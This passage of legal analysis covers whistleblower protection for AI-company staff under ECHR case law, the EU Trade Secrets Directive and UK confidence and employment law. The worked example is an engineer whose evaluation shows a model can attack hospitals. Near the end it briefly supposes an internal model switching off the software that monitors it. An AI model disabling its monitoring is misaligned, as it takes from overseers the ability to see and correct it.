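1. Unlawful acts or practices.
2. Conduct that is legal but reprehensible.
3. Matters that spark a public debate about whether they harm the public interest.

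The third grade is the least certain for AI staff. The Court described it as information about "the functioning of public authorities", but added that information of public interest may sometimes concern private companies. An engineer would do better to argue that her managers' conduct is reprehensible.

The practices Halet disclosed were legal and part of his firm's normal business, so managers were unlikely to stop them. The Court therefore accepted that he could report them outside the firm without raising them internally first, and could go to the media where necessary.

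All five dissenting judges objected to the third grade. Four of them wrote in a joint opinion that illegality is fairly easy to identify and reprehensible conduct is harder, but that almost anything could spark a debate, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They thought this would weaken professional secrecy and leave whistleblowers and prosecutors to guess the outcome. They were also surprised that the majority had added so much to the harm side of the balance and still ruled for Halet.

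The history of the case supports their complaint about predictability. The Luxembourg courts and the first Strasbourg chamber found that Halet's disclosure of the 16 documents was not justified, and the Grand Chamber then found that it was. But removing the third grade would not solve the problem, since most of the disagreement was about how much the documents contributed to the debate and how much harm their disclosure did. Judges would still have to weigh that contribution and harm if the law protected only reports of reprehensible or illegal conduct.

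### Rulings since Halet

The European Court of Human Rights has kept the six criteria since *Halet*, and its guide lists several later cases that show who can use them. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), an Armenian court had ordered a man to pay damages for defamation after he wrote privately to a former colleague's superiors, accusing the colleague of corruption. The European Court found a violation and extended whistleblower protection to inside information that a person obtains after leaving a job. A researcher who has resigned from an AI developer may therefore be able to rely on what former colleagues tell her.

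In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), an actor told journalists about the terms of his contract despite a confidentiality clause. The Court found no violation in the fine he received, because he was not trying to expose wrongdoing and was not one of a small group who knew the facts. An AI employee who reveals only her own pay and share options could fail for the same reasons.

*Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) is closer to the position of an AI researcher. A private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after he gave a journalist sensitive information about it, and the Court found a violation. But the Court did not decide whether he was a whistleblower, so the case offers little guidance on how to apply the six criteria.

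### An unpublished evaluation of a lawful model

Suppose the hospital-software engineer's model is too small to fall under Article 55 of the AI Act. Her test still shows that the model can attack hospitals, and her managers still plan to release it without safeguards, but no law forbids the release. If her country's whistleblower law covers only breaches of law, it does not protect her. She also cannot be sure that a court would regard the release as misconduct under Article 5(b).

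The public interest in the test result is strong. Knowingly exposing hospitals to attack looks reprehensible even if it is legal, and in *Heinisch* the risk to patients mattered more than whether anyone had committed fraud. Criminals could also use the model against hospitals in other countries, and *Halet* allows courts to consider the effect on people there. If her managers had postponed the release to fix the problem, the result would be little more than a matter for debate.

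Authenticity should also favour her, because the evaluation is genuine and she ran the test. She should check whether a later test gave a different result. Some anger at her managers would not necessarily undermine her good faith, but a court could refuse protection if it concludes that she mainly wanted revenge.

Whom she tells could decide the case. She can cite *Halet* to argue that she need not complain first to managers who have already approved a lawful release, but that does not entitle her to go straight to a newspaper. Since the AI Office also accepts reports of dangers that break no law, a court may expect her to report there before going to the press, unless the release is too close.

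The harm her disclosure could cause is the strongest argument against her. The company could lose sales, and a rival could copy its scoring method. More seriously, the prompts in the evaluation could help someone attack a hospital, and Halet's tax returns posed no comparable risk. Because the Grand Chamber requires courts to count harm to third parties and the public, the company can rely on the danger of such an attack even though its own model creates it.

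She would therefore have a good case if she sent the results and test conditions to the AI Office and left out the working prompts. If she gave the full evaluation to a newspaper, she would probably lose on harm, even if the public had a strong interest in knowing about the model. The severity of the penalty would still matter. A court could order her to return the file and stop sharing it, yet find that a criminal conviction went too far.

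## Raising the public interest defence in the UK

If the hospital-software engineer worked in London and sent her evaluation to an outsider, her employer would probably sue her for breach of confidence. Her main defence would be that the public interest justified the disclosure. Judges developed both the claim and the defence case by case, so no statute lists the conditions she must meet.

### Why UK law has no copy of Article 5

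Regulation 3 of the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 takes its test of unlawfulness from breach of confidence, so a claim under the Regulations should fail whenever the public interest justifies the disclosure. But an employee would not learn this from reading the Regulations. Aplin and Arnold (2019) note in *UK implementation of the Trade Secrets Directive* that the government made no explicit attempt to include the Directive's rules on lawful disclosure.

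The government thought it did not need to implement Article 5. In February 2018, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on draft regulations concerning trade secrets* listed the article among the provisions that UK law already covered, through human rights law, trade union legislation and the common law's public interest exception. It also cited a policy against "gold plating", or going beyond a directive's minimum requirements. That policy cannot explain why Article 5 was omitted, because its exceptions are among those requirements.

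More than 20 groups, including Transparency International UK and the National Union of Journalists, objected in an open letter published by Real Media (2018). They wanted the exceptions written into the Regulations because they feared legal ambiguity would discourage whistleblowers. They also wanted penalties for abusive lawsuits and strict limits on the damages companies could claim from employees. They thought it unfair that a company would have six years to sue (five in Scotland) when a whistleblower had three months to bring an employment claim.

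The government changed some of its draft but rejected these requests. In May 2018, the Intellectual Property Office's *Government response to technical consultation on Trade Secrets Regulations* repeated that measures already clearly available in UK law did not need copying. The government also declined to use the Directive's optional limit on employees' damages, because courts could already keep damages fair.

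A defence existed, as the government said, but an English judge weighs the disclosure against the duty of confidence and may decide either way, whereas Article 5(b) requires a court to dismiss the claim if the disclosure meets its conditions. Brexit removed the main ways of testing whether the English defence satisfied Article 5(b). The Commission can no longer sue the UK for transposing Article 5 badly, and UK judges can no longer refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Pierce (2019), in *The Trade Secrets Directive*, expected that UK courts might still be reluctant to depart from EU rulings, but there are none on Article 5(b).

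The engineer could still try to rely on Article 5(b) through regulation 3(2), which applies the Directive's safeguards to the wider confidence remedies, but this is a fallback at best. It does not help her if the information is confidential but not a trade secret, and the company could avoid the argument by seeking only remedies that the Regulations provide.

### What the company has to prove

In *Coco v A N Clark* (1968), an inventor accused a manufacturer of using his design for a moped engine after their negotiations broke down. The judge set out three elements of breach of confidence, which courts still use:

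1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence", so it is neither public nor trivial.
2. The defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence.
3. The defendant used or disclosed it without permission, to the detriment of the person who shared it.

An AI developer will usually be able to prove all three elements of breach of confidence against an employee. The engineer's evaluation is unpublished, she learned the result through her job, and disclosing it could cost the company sales. A newspaper that knows she is breaking a confidence owes the same duty, so the company can sue the newspaper too.

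Breach of confidence also covers more than trade secrets. Pierce explains that under the traditional law of confidence, the steps a company took to protect information are one factor among several, whereas the Regulations make reasonable steps a condition of trade-secret protection. In *HRH Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that Prince Charles's travel journals remained confidential even assuming he had sent them to between 50 and 75 people. A developer that posts its evaluation results in a chat channel open to all staff may therefore lose its trade-secret claim but still win for breach of confidence.

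A former employee has slightly more freedom. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that the duty of confidentiality implied into every employment contract narrows when the job ends, and then protects only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity. Most AI developers will have added an express confidentiality clause that continues after employment ends.

Lambert (2018), in *Transposing the Trade Secrets Directive into English Law*, suggests that breach of contract might also make a disclosure unlawful under the Regulations, because regulation 3 does not describe breach of confidence as the only route. A company relying on breach of contract to avoid the public interest defence would probably fail, because the explanatory note to the Regulations treats the law of confidence as decisive, and English courts consider the public interest even where the duty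 of confidence is in a contract.

### From crime to public interest

The defence began as a rule about wrongdoing. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers sued a former clerk to stop him revealing how it did business. He replied that the firm had been defrauding its customers. The judge held that this would be a good defence if he could prove it, because "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity".

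*Initial Services v Putterill* (1967) extended the rule beyond crime and fraud. A laundry company's sales manager resigned and gave internal documents to a newspaper. He said the company had unlawfully failed to register a price-fixing agreement and had misled customers about why its prices had risen. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out his defence. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said the exception covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, including planned misconduct.

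An engineer who wants to speak before a release may have a stronger defence in England than under Article 5(b), where it is uncertain whether wrongdoing that has not happened yet counts. *Putterill* covers planned misconduct, so she can rely on it if her managers plan to tell hospitals that the model is harmless. But she would still have to show misconduct, and a company that honestly releases a dangerous model after an internal argument about the risk may not have committed any. In that case she would need to rely on *Lion Laboratories*, which does not require misconduct.

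### Doubts about a breath-testing device

Lion Laboratories made the Intoximeter, which the police used to measure drivers' alcohol levels. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press. The documents indicated faults that could have led to a significant number of drivers being wrongly convicted. The company obtained an injunction against the former employees and Express Newspapers until trial, and the defendants appealed.

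In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, nobody disputed that the documents were confidential or that the employees had taken them without permission. The company's lawyers argued that only serious misconduct could justify the leak, and nobody had accused the company of any. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and lifted the injunction. Lord Justice Griffiths thought the old rule had arisen simply because most justified leaks exposed disgraceful or criminal behaviour, and he saw no sensible reason to limit the defence to those cases.

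Lord Justice Stephenson cautioned that the public is curious about many things that are no real concern of theirs, that newspapers profit from publishing them, and that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body instead of the press. But these documents concerned a machine that might be helping to punish innocent people, so he was willing to let the public see them although nobody had proved that any driver had been wrongly convicted. He also said that the public may have a right to confidential information "irrespective of the motive of the informer".

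An AI engineer with internal evidence that a product may be unsafe can draw a close comparison with *Lion Laboratories*. As in that case, outsiders cannot easily find the fault, and the harm could reach people who have never dealt with the company. She can rely on the case to argue that the danger itself justifies disclosure, even if her managers have neither broken the law nor lied.

The comparison fails in two ways, though. The police were already using the Intoximeter, and its readings helped to convict people, but if the engineer's model is still six weeks from release, her managers may still fix it. Drivers also had few other ways to protect themselves, whereas a hospital that learns of a threat can repair or disconnect its systems. According to the case digest *Evidence* (2019), a court held in a case reported in 1985 that defendants could not challenge the general reliability of an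 approved device in individual prosecutions.

The contents of the documents matter even more. The prompts in the engineer's evaluation could help someone attack a hospital if she published them, whereas publishing the memos in *Lion Laboratories* could not make the faulty breath test less accurate. A judge could therefore accept everything in that case and still stop her from publishing the prompts.

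The engineer's position is stronger in one respect, because no UK authority approves general-purpose AI models before release. The government had approved the Intoximeter and could have withdrawn its approval, so it was an obvious authority to complain to, although it had its own decision to defend. If the company argues that the engineer should have gone to a regulator with the power to stop the launch, she can reply that there was no obvious one.

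The Court of Appeal ruled only that the defendants had an arguable defence and that the press should be free to publish before trial. It did not find that the device was faulty or that the employees would win at trial.

### Telling the right person

In *Putterill*, Lord Denning added the condition that the employee must tell someone with a proper interest in receiving the information. He thought an employee should usually report a crime to the police and an unregistered price-fixing agreement to the official who kept the register, but that some misconduct might justify going to the press.

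In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984), the *Daily Mirror* had obtained recordings of a jockey's telephone calls from people who had illegally tapped his line. The newspaper said the recordings showed he had broken the rules of racing. The Court of Appeal stopped it from publishing them before trial, because giving them to the police or the Jockey Club, which regulated the sport, would have served the public interest just as well.

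A company finds it much harder to stop a report to a regulator. In *Re a Company's Application* (1989), a financial firm dismissed its compliance officer, who then threatened to report it to its regulator and the tax authorities. The firm accused him of trying to extract money from it. The judge forbade the officer to disclose the firm's information generally but refused to stop him from telling those authorities about matters within their responsibility. The judge did not investigate whether the allegations were true, because that was the authorities' job, and he refused to block the reports even if the officer acted out of malice.

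This is probably the most useful precedent for an AI employee. If the model is built into a medical device, the engineer can send the test result to the medicines and medical devices regulator. If the developer trained it on patient records without permission, she can tell the data protection regulator. The judge's reasoning protects a report only as far as the recipient is responsible for its subject, so in each case she should leave out material unrelated to that regulator's work.

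The proper recipient is harder to identify when a disclosure concerns a general-purpose model that can attack hospital networks. AISI tests models for this kind of ability, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises hospitals on defending themselves, but neither body can forbid the release. A judge would still have good reason to accept either as a proper recipient, because the test in *Putterill* is whether the recipient has a proper interest in the information, and a body that can warn hospitals or check the result has one. The company would argue that *Re a Company's Application* concerned authorities with legal powers over the firm, but that argument seems weak where no such authority exists.

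### Weighing secrecy against disclosure

In *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)* (1988), the government tried to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired MI5 officer. It failed largely because the book was already on sale abroad. Lord Goff explained in his judgment that, under the modern form of the defence, a stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh the public interest in keeping confidences, whatever kind of information is involved. He also warned that a bare allegation of wrongdoing is not enough. Someone who wants to publish must make the enquiries reasonably open to them and have a credible allegation from an apparently reliable source.

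After the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force, courts had to decide how much weight a breach of confidence should still carry. The leading case on this question is *Prince of Wales*. An employee in the Prince's private office had leaked his journal about the handover of Hong Kong, and the *Mail on Sunday* published extracts. The newspaper argued that the public had an interest in the political opinions of the heir to the throne.

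The newspaper lost. *Confidential information* (New Law Journal, 2007) summarises the test as whether it is in the public interest "that the duty of confidence should be breached", not simply whether the information is a matter of public interest. This is a test of proportionality. The court considers what the information is, whether the owner has a legitimate reason to keep it secret, and whether restricting free speech is necessary to protect that secrecy. It gives weight to the employee's promise of confidentiality because employers need to share information with staff without expecting it to appear in a newspaper.

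An employee will lose if she shows only that an evaluation of a powerful AI model is a matter of public interest in the ordinary sense, because almost any such evaluation is. She also needs a reason for breaking the confidence. Suppose the company has found the hospital flaw, postponed the release and told the software's makers, who need a month to repair it. The company and the hospitals both have a legitimate reason for secrecy during that month. If the company has told nobody and intends to release the model anyway, its reason for secrecy is mainly commercial.

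Removing sensitive details can affect whether a court allows disclosure. In 2001 London's transport authorities went to court over a Deloitte report on the planned partial privatisation of the Underground. The report was subject to a contractual duty of confidence. According to the judgment on the case-law database BAILII, the High Court judge lifted an injunction after the defendants promised to publish only a redacted version, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. An engineer who removes the attack prompts, customer names and scoring method before disclosing her evaluation is asking the court for a similar compromise.

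### Non-disclosure agreements

An express promise of confidentiality makes the defence harder to establish, especially if the promise was made to settle a dispute. The Court of Appeal case *ABC & Others v Telegraph Media Group Limited* (2018) arose because the *Daily Telegraph* wanted to report allegations against a businessman, later named as Sir Philip Green. Fieldfisher's *ABC & Ors v Telegraph Media Group [2018] EWCA Civ 2329* explains that five employees had used his companies' grievance procedures to accuse him of discreditable conduct. Green denied behaving unlawfully. The employees had settled their complaints and signed non-disclosure agreements.

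The High Court refused to stop the newspaper, but the Court of Appeal granted an injunction until trial. *ABC v Telegraph Media Group, NDAs and interim injunctions* (Bridgman Baker, 2018) describes how the judges accepted that the public interest extends to exposing crimes and other recognised wrongdoing, and that people were concerned about non-disclosure agreements being used to silence employees. But they gave considerable weight to agreements that both sides had entered freely to end a dispute.

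The details of those agreements mattered. Lewis Silkin's *Non-disclosure agreement injunction granted by Court of Appeal* concludes that employees should get independent legal advice before signing, and that an agreement should not stop them from reporting misconduct to the police or a regulator. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that purports to prevent a protected disclosure.

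The standard confidentiality clause in an engineer's employment contract strengthens the company's case, as the contract did in *Prince of Wales*, but it should count for less than a settlement reached with legal advice. The engineer probably signed it on her first day, without a lawyer and without knowing what she might later discover. A new promise of silence that a departing researcher signs to keep his shares falls somewhere in between. A judge is more likely to hold him to it if the company gave him a lawyer and time to think, but may give it little weight if the company threatened to take away equity he had already earned.

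Two days after the judgment in Green's favour, a member of the House of Lords named him in Parliament, where the law protects speakers from being sued. In February 2019 the High Court allowed his companies to withdraw their claim, according to the case note *Arcadia Group Ltd and Others v Telegraph Media Group Ltd*. There was never a trial to decide whether the public interest outweighed the agreements.

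### Stopping a disclosure before trial

Whether the court grants an injunction often decides the whole dispute. An injunction that delays the engineer's disclosure for eight weeks would let the company release the model before anyone reads her evaluation. Without one, she can disclose the information, and the company cannot make it secret again by winning the case later.

Section 12 of the Human Rights Act makes these orders harder to get. A court may restrain publication before trial only if it is satisfied that the company is likely to establish at trial that publication should not be allowed. If the defendant is absent, the company must show that it took all practicable steps to notify her or had compelling reasons not to. The court must also pay particular regard to freedom of expression. If the material is journalistic, the court considers how far the public already has the information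 and whether publication would be in the public interest.

The House of Lords interpreted the word "likely" in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), which also involved a whistleblower. A nightclub company dismissed its financial controller, who took copies of documents and gave them to a Liverpool newspaper, along with allegations of corruption. The Lords lifted an injunction against further publication. They held that a company seeking such an injunction must usually show that it will probably win at trial. A lower likelihood of success can be enough where disclosure could have particularly grave consequences, or where the judge needs a short order to allow time for a proper hearing.

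The exception for grave consequences could hurt an AI employee who wants to publish working instructions for attacking a hospital, because the company can argue that even a modest chance of success at trial justifies an order. Judges take such arguments seriously. In September 2023 the High Court forbade anyone to reveal that the Ministry of Defence had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, or that the order itself existed. A judge decided to lift the order in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force that summer. It ended in July 2025, after a government review concluded that the danger to the people named was lower than officials had feared. The AI employee can largely avoid the problem by offering to withhold the dangerous details.

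Section 12 may not apply to a private report, because sending a document to one regulator may not count as "publication". If section 12 does not apply, the company only has to show that it has a serious case and that the balance of convenience favours an order. *Re a Company's Application* should still protect a report to a proper authority.

Courts can also narrow an order or speed up the trial. In *ABC*, the judges thought the draft injunction too wide and proposed limiting it to the individual allegations and the agreements themselves, according to the law firm Wiggin. They also ordered a speedy trial because they considered delay in publishing matters of public interest undesirable. An engineer facing an injunction should ask for a narrower order and a speedy trial, and tell the judge the planned release date. She should also ask for an express exception that lets her report to regulators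 and get legal advice.

A company that obtains an interim order normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be unjustified. An employee who disobeys the order commits contempt of court, even if she would have won at trial, and a judge can imprison her for up to two years.

### What an employee may owe if she loses

The company can ask for a permanent injunction and the return of its documents, as well as money. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trade secrets added protection in force* (2018) explains that the company can seek the remedies for breach of confidence in addition to, or instead of, those in the Regulations.

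Under regulation 17, an employee who knew or should have known that she was disclosing a trade secret unlawfully owes damages that reflect the actual harm. These can include the company's lost profits, any unfair profit she made and non-financial harm. A court can instead base the damages on the price of a licence to use the secret. That method makes more sense against a competitor who copied a training technique than against an engineer who warned a regulator and earned nothing.

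Actual harm can be difficult to prove. If customers leave because the engineer revealed that the model is dangerous, the company has to separate the effect of the leak from the effect of the danger. The loss is easier to value when a rival uses a leaked scoring method. A report to a regulator that keeps the document secret may cause little loss.

An engineer may fear legal costs more than damages. The loser of an English civil case usually pays most of the winner's costs, and a High Court dispute over trade secrets can easily cost more than she earns in a year. If she broke a settlement agreement, the company may also try to recover the settlement payment.

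### Comparing the defence with Article 5(b)

If nobody has misbehaved, an engineer in London has a better defence than an engineer protected only by Article 5(b). Under *Lion Laboratories*, she can argue that a serious danger is enough to justify disclosure, while under Article 5(b) she has to describe her managers' conduct as misconduct or wrongdoing. Her motive also matters less. The judges in *Lion Laboratories* and *Re a Company's Application* were prepared to allow disclosure by informers whose motives might have been bad, but a French court could count the same motives against an informer. The public interest defence, unlike Article 5(b), also applies to contract claims.

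In other respects she is worse off. An English judge may decide that she should have gone to a regulator before a newspaper, which Article 5(b) does not require. The judge will also weigh the harm to the company, the terms of her contract and how much she disclosed. She can therefore prove wrongdoing and still lose because she revealed too much to the wrong person.

Defenders of the English approach can argue that only a flexible rule could have led to the decision in *Lion Laboratories*. A list written in 1967 would probably have covered crime and misconduct but left out a faulty machine made by an honest company. AI may produce dangers that no legislator has thought of, and a judge can respond to them without waiting for a new statute.

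The groups that wrote to the government in 2018 worried about the employee who must decide whether to disclose before any judge has considered her case. Their worry is justified for disclosures to the press. In *ABC*, the High Court and the Court of Appeal reached opposite conclusions on the same facts within weeks, and both sides had expensive lawyers. Newspapers fought many of the leading cases because they could afford to lose. An engineer with a mortgage is more likely to stay silent, or to settle as soon as the company's solicitors write to her.

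English law is more predictable than its critics suggest when an employee reports to a regulator. A court is unlikely to stop an employee from giving a proper authority the evidence it needs, and the company will struggle to prove much loss. The government could have told employees this in one line of the Regulations without depriving companies of anything they were entitled to keep.

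## Making a protected disclosure under UK employment law

The public interest defence can defeat a claim for breach of confidence, but it does not stop a company from dismissing the employee. The hospital-software engineer in London needs Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 for that protection. Parliament added it through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and it applies in England, Wales and Scotland. If she loses her job, an employment tribunal will ask whether she was a worker, whether she disclosed information, what she reasonably believed about it, and whether the Act allowed her to disclose it to that recipient.

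### Workers and contractors

Part IVA protects employees, agency workers, trainees and people who personally do work for a business under some other kind of contract. A researcher who has resigned can also make a protected disclosure about her former employer.

Freelancers are less certain of protection. Someone who runs a business testing models for several developers may be dealing with them as clients, and people are not normally their clients' workers. A tester employed by an outside firm has protection against that firm, but the developer whose model she tests may be the one to retaliate. *Day v Health Education England* (2017) could help her. The Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor employed by a hospital might also have protection against the separate body that arranged his training, if that body had substantially determined the terms on which he worked.

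Job applicants outside the National Health Service have no protection, as the whistleblowing charity Protect explains in its account of another Court of Appeal ruling. A candidate who learns at an interview that a developer falsifies its test results and reports it cannot rely on Part IVA if the developer then rejects her. The EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect her.

### Giving information

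A worker has to disclose information, and a bare accusation may contain none. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a hospital. A worker who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks is disclosing information, while one who only tells managers that they are breaking health and safety rules is making an allegation.

Tribunals began to apply the distinction between information and allegations too rigidly, and the Court of Appeal corrected them in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). It held that an allegation can also contain information, provided it has enough factual content to tend to show one of the listed types of wrongdoing.

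An email saying "this launch is reckless" would probably fail this test. The engineer should say that the model broke into a simulated hospital network in most of her test runs, give the release date, and add that the release plan contains no safeguards. She can pass the test without attaching the evaluation or handing over the scoring method or the attack prompts.

### Believing that the disclosure is in the public interest

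The leading case on the public interest is *Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mr Nurmohamed, a director at an estate agency's Mayfair office, told his superiors that the firm was understating its profits by £2 million to £3 million, which reduced the commission of about 100 senior managers, including him. The firm dismissed him and argued that he had been protecting his own income.

In Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed (2017), the Court of Appeal ruled for the worker. A worker must genuinely and reasonably believe, when making the disclosure, that it is in the public interest, but this need not be the main reason for making it. The tribunal should consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how seriously it affects them, whether it is deliberate and who is responsible.

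The engineer passes this test easily, because her information concerns the safety of patients who have no connection with her company. A researcher who complains only that the company miscalculated his own bonus would probably fail it. Employers rarely dispute whether a disclosure meets the test, according to the National Law Review's summary of a current government consultation.

A disclosure made out of spite can still be protected. Parliament abolished the good-faith requirement in 2013, but a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith.

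### Finding a listed type of wrongdoing

The subjects that qualify under section 43B are crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage and, since April 2026, sexual harassment. Deliberately concealing information about any of these also qualifies. Acas, the government-funded workplace advice service, confirms in *What someone can whistleblow about* that the wrongdoing can be in the future or overseas.

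The worker needs a reasonable belief that her information tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing listed in the Employment Rights Act 1996. She can be wrong about the law. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer reported remarks that he thought amounted to the crime of inciting racial hatred. The college said the remarks concerned religion, which the offence did not cover. The Court of Appeal held that his belief could still be reasonable.

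**Breach of a legal obligation** is hard for AI staff to rely on because the UK has no general AI safety statute. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and finds that it does not target the people who create AI systems.

Breaking a safety policy does not by itself breach a legal obligation. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), a broker had objected to her manager trading under her name. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation, and that the employment tribunal should have identified the obligation she had in mind. Likewise, a company can break a voluntary promise to test models before release without breaching a legal obligation.

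The engineer may find an obligation elsewhere. If the company's contract with a hospital requires it to test the model, failing to do so breaches a legal obligation. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to run their businesses, so far as reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health or safety risks. Nobody seems to have tested in court whether releasing a model can breach that duty, but the wording is broad enough to make her belief reasonable.

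Selling an AI model may even be a crime under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A company that sells a general-purpose model will say that nearly all its customers are honest. That defence is weaker if managers read a forecast that criminals would use the model against hospitals and then decided to sell it to anyone who pays.

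**Danger to health or safety** suits the engineer better because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. The section covers danger to "any individual", so it includes patients as well as the company's staff.

The word "likely" causes a difficulty, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) to mean more probable than not. Suppose a biologist at an AI developer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that a new model will help someone release a pathogen. If she has to believe that a release is probable, she has no protection for reporting a risk that most people would consider intolerable. But the Act requires only that somebody's safety is likely to be "endangered". She can argue that a one-in-twenty chance of a release is already a danger, just as a reckless driver endangers pedestrians even if he is unlikely to hit one. This seems the better reading,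 but her protection should not have to depend on it.

Some AI risks fit neither category well. An engineer might discover that an internal model has been switching off the software that monitors it, and that managers have ignored this. No law requires the company to monitor the model, and she may be unable to say whose safety is at risk. Unless she can explain how the behaviour could lead to physical harm, a tribunal may find that her report falls outside the list.

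### Choosing a recipient

A disclosure that passes all these tests is called a qualifying disclosure. It becomes a protected disclosure only if the worker makes it to a permitted recipient, on these conditions:

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| **Her employer**, or another person responsible for the problem (section 43C) | None |
| **A legal adviser** (section 43D) | She is obtaining legal advice |
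| **A prescribed person**, such as a regulator (section 43F) | She reasonably believes that the problem is within the recipient's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| **Anyone else**, including the press (section 43G) | She reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, she is not acting for personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation if she does. If there is no prescribed person for the problem, a reasonable belief that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence is also enough |
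| **Anyone else**, where the problem is exceptionally serious (section 43H) | She reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, she is not acting for personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances |

Workers do not generally have to complain internally before going to a prescribed person, as Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) points out. The government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* also mentions reports to ministers, but only people who work for government departments or statutory bodies can use that route, so it is not open to an engineer at a private developer.

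She might be able to warn the maker of the hospital software under section 43C. If the danger is mainly a flaw in the maker's product, she can argue that the maker is responsible for it and that no further conditions apply. Her employer will answer that the flaw was harmless until its own model could exploit it. If a tribunal agreed, she would have to satisfy section 43G or 43H instead.

If an engineer discloses to a newspaper, the tribunal would consider how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, what her employer did about any earlier report, and whether she followed the company's procedure. Under section 43G, it must also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence the employer owed to somebody else, so leaving a hospital's name and network details in her documents weakens her case.

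Section 43H applies only if the problem is in fact exceptionally serious. A reasonable belief that it is exceptionally serious is not enough. A model that strangers are about to use against hospitals could qualify, but a tribunal would be harder to persuade if a regulator could have acted before the release.

### Finding a prescribed person for AI

There are more than 90 prescribed persons, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). Each may hear only about the subjects listed beside its name, and none has AI safety as its subject:

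- **AISI** does not appear to be on the list, although it is the public body best able to understand the engineer's evaluation.
- **The Information Commissioner** may hear about breaches of data protection and freedom of information law, such as the misuse of patient records, but not about a model's ability to hack.
- **Ofcom**, the communications regulator, may hear about telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. An employee could report that a social network's image generator produces illegal content and that managers have hidden this.
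- **Members of Parliament** may hear about any subject on the list, whichever body it belongs to. They cannot receive a prescribed-person disclosure on a subject that belongs to nobody.

The best route for the hospital evaluation may be a report to a health and safety regulator, though few engineers would think of it. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils are prescribed persons for health and safety, which includes dangers that people's work creates for the public. Councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so on paper the engineer could report a dangerous model to the London borough where her company rents its office.

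A council officer probably would not know what to do with the report. But if the subject falls within the council's remit, an MP may also receive a disclosure about it, and can raise it with ministers the same day. The engineer should say explicitly that she is reporting a danger to public health and safety.

If she would rather tell AISI, she has to satisfy section 43G or 43H, as she would to tell a newspaper. AISI's expertise and its duty to handle secrets carefully should make the disclosure much easier to justify as reasonable. She still has to meet one of the other conditions, and the simplest is to have already told her employer. Before contacting AISI, she should email the result to a manager, explain the danger and keep proof that she sent it.

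### What section 43J does to a confidentiality clause

Section 43J voids a term in an agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement or a promise not to sue as well as an employment contract, so far as the term would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the term remains in force. The engineer's contract cannot stop her from making a protected report to a regulator, but it can still stop her from sending the scoring method to a competitor.

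Section 43J refers to agreements with the employer, so it may not cover a share agreement with the employer's parent company. For example, a researcher in London may work for a UK subsidiary but have signed her share agreement with its American parent. If that agreement contains a promise of silence, the parent could argue that section 43J does not apply because it never employed her. She would reply that the two companies acted together as her employer. It would be safer to have a lawyer add an express exception for protected disclosures before she signs.

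It is less clear whether section 43J also defeats a claim for breach of confidence, which does not depend on a contract. A company could accept that its clause is void and still sue for breach of confidence. It would argue that Parliament knew how to protect people from lawsuits and did not do so here, whereas Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive gives whistleblowers express immunity.

The engineer has good arguments against a claim for breach of confidence. An employee's duty of confidence normally follows the terms of her contract, so it would be strange for a court to use that claim to enforce silence that Parliament has forbidden the company to enforce through the contract. She would also rely on the public interest defence, and Parliament's decision to protect this kind of disclosure is strong evidence that it is in the public interest. If the company sued her because she had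 made the disclosure, she could argue in a tribunal that the lawsuit was unlawful retaliation.

No leading case seems to settle the question. The safest view is that section 43J defeats the contract claim and that a protected disclosure makes the public interest defence much stronger without guaranteeing it. Section 43J does not protect her against claims by other people whose secrets she reveals. If the incident log she hands over contains a customer's confidential data, the customer can sue her for breach of confidence, and she would need the public interest defence.

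### Claims after retaliation

A worker can claim compensation if her employer subjects her to a detriment, such as a demotion or a bad reference, because she made a protected disclosure. Dismissing an employee is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason. An employee can bring an unfair dismissal claim on this ground from her first day in the job, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply.

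Compensation for whistleblowers can be large, and managers who punish them may have to pay it personally. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), an oil company had dismissed its chief executive after he raised concerns about how it was run. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of more than £1.7 million and held two directors personally liable for it along with the company.

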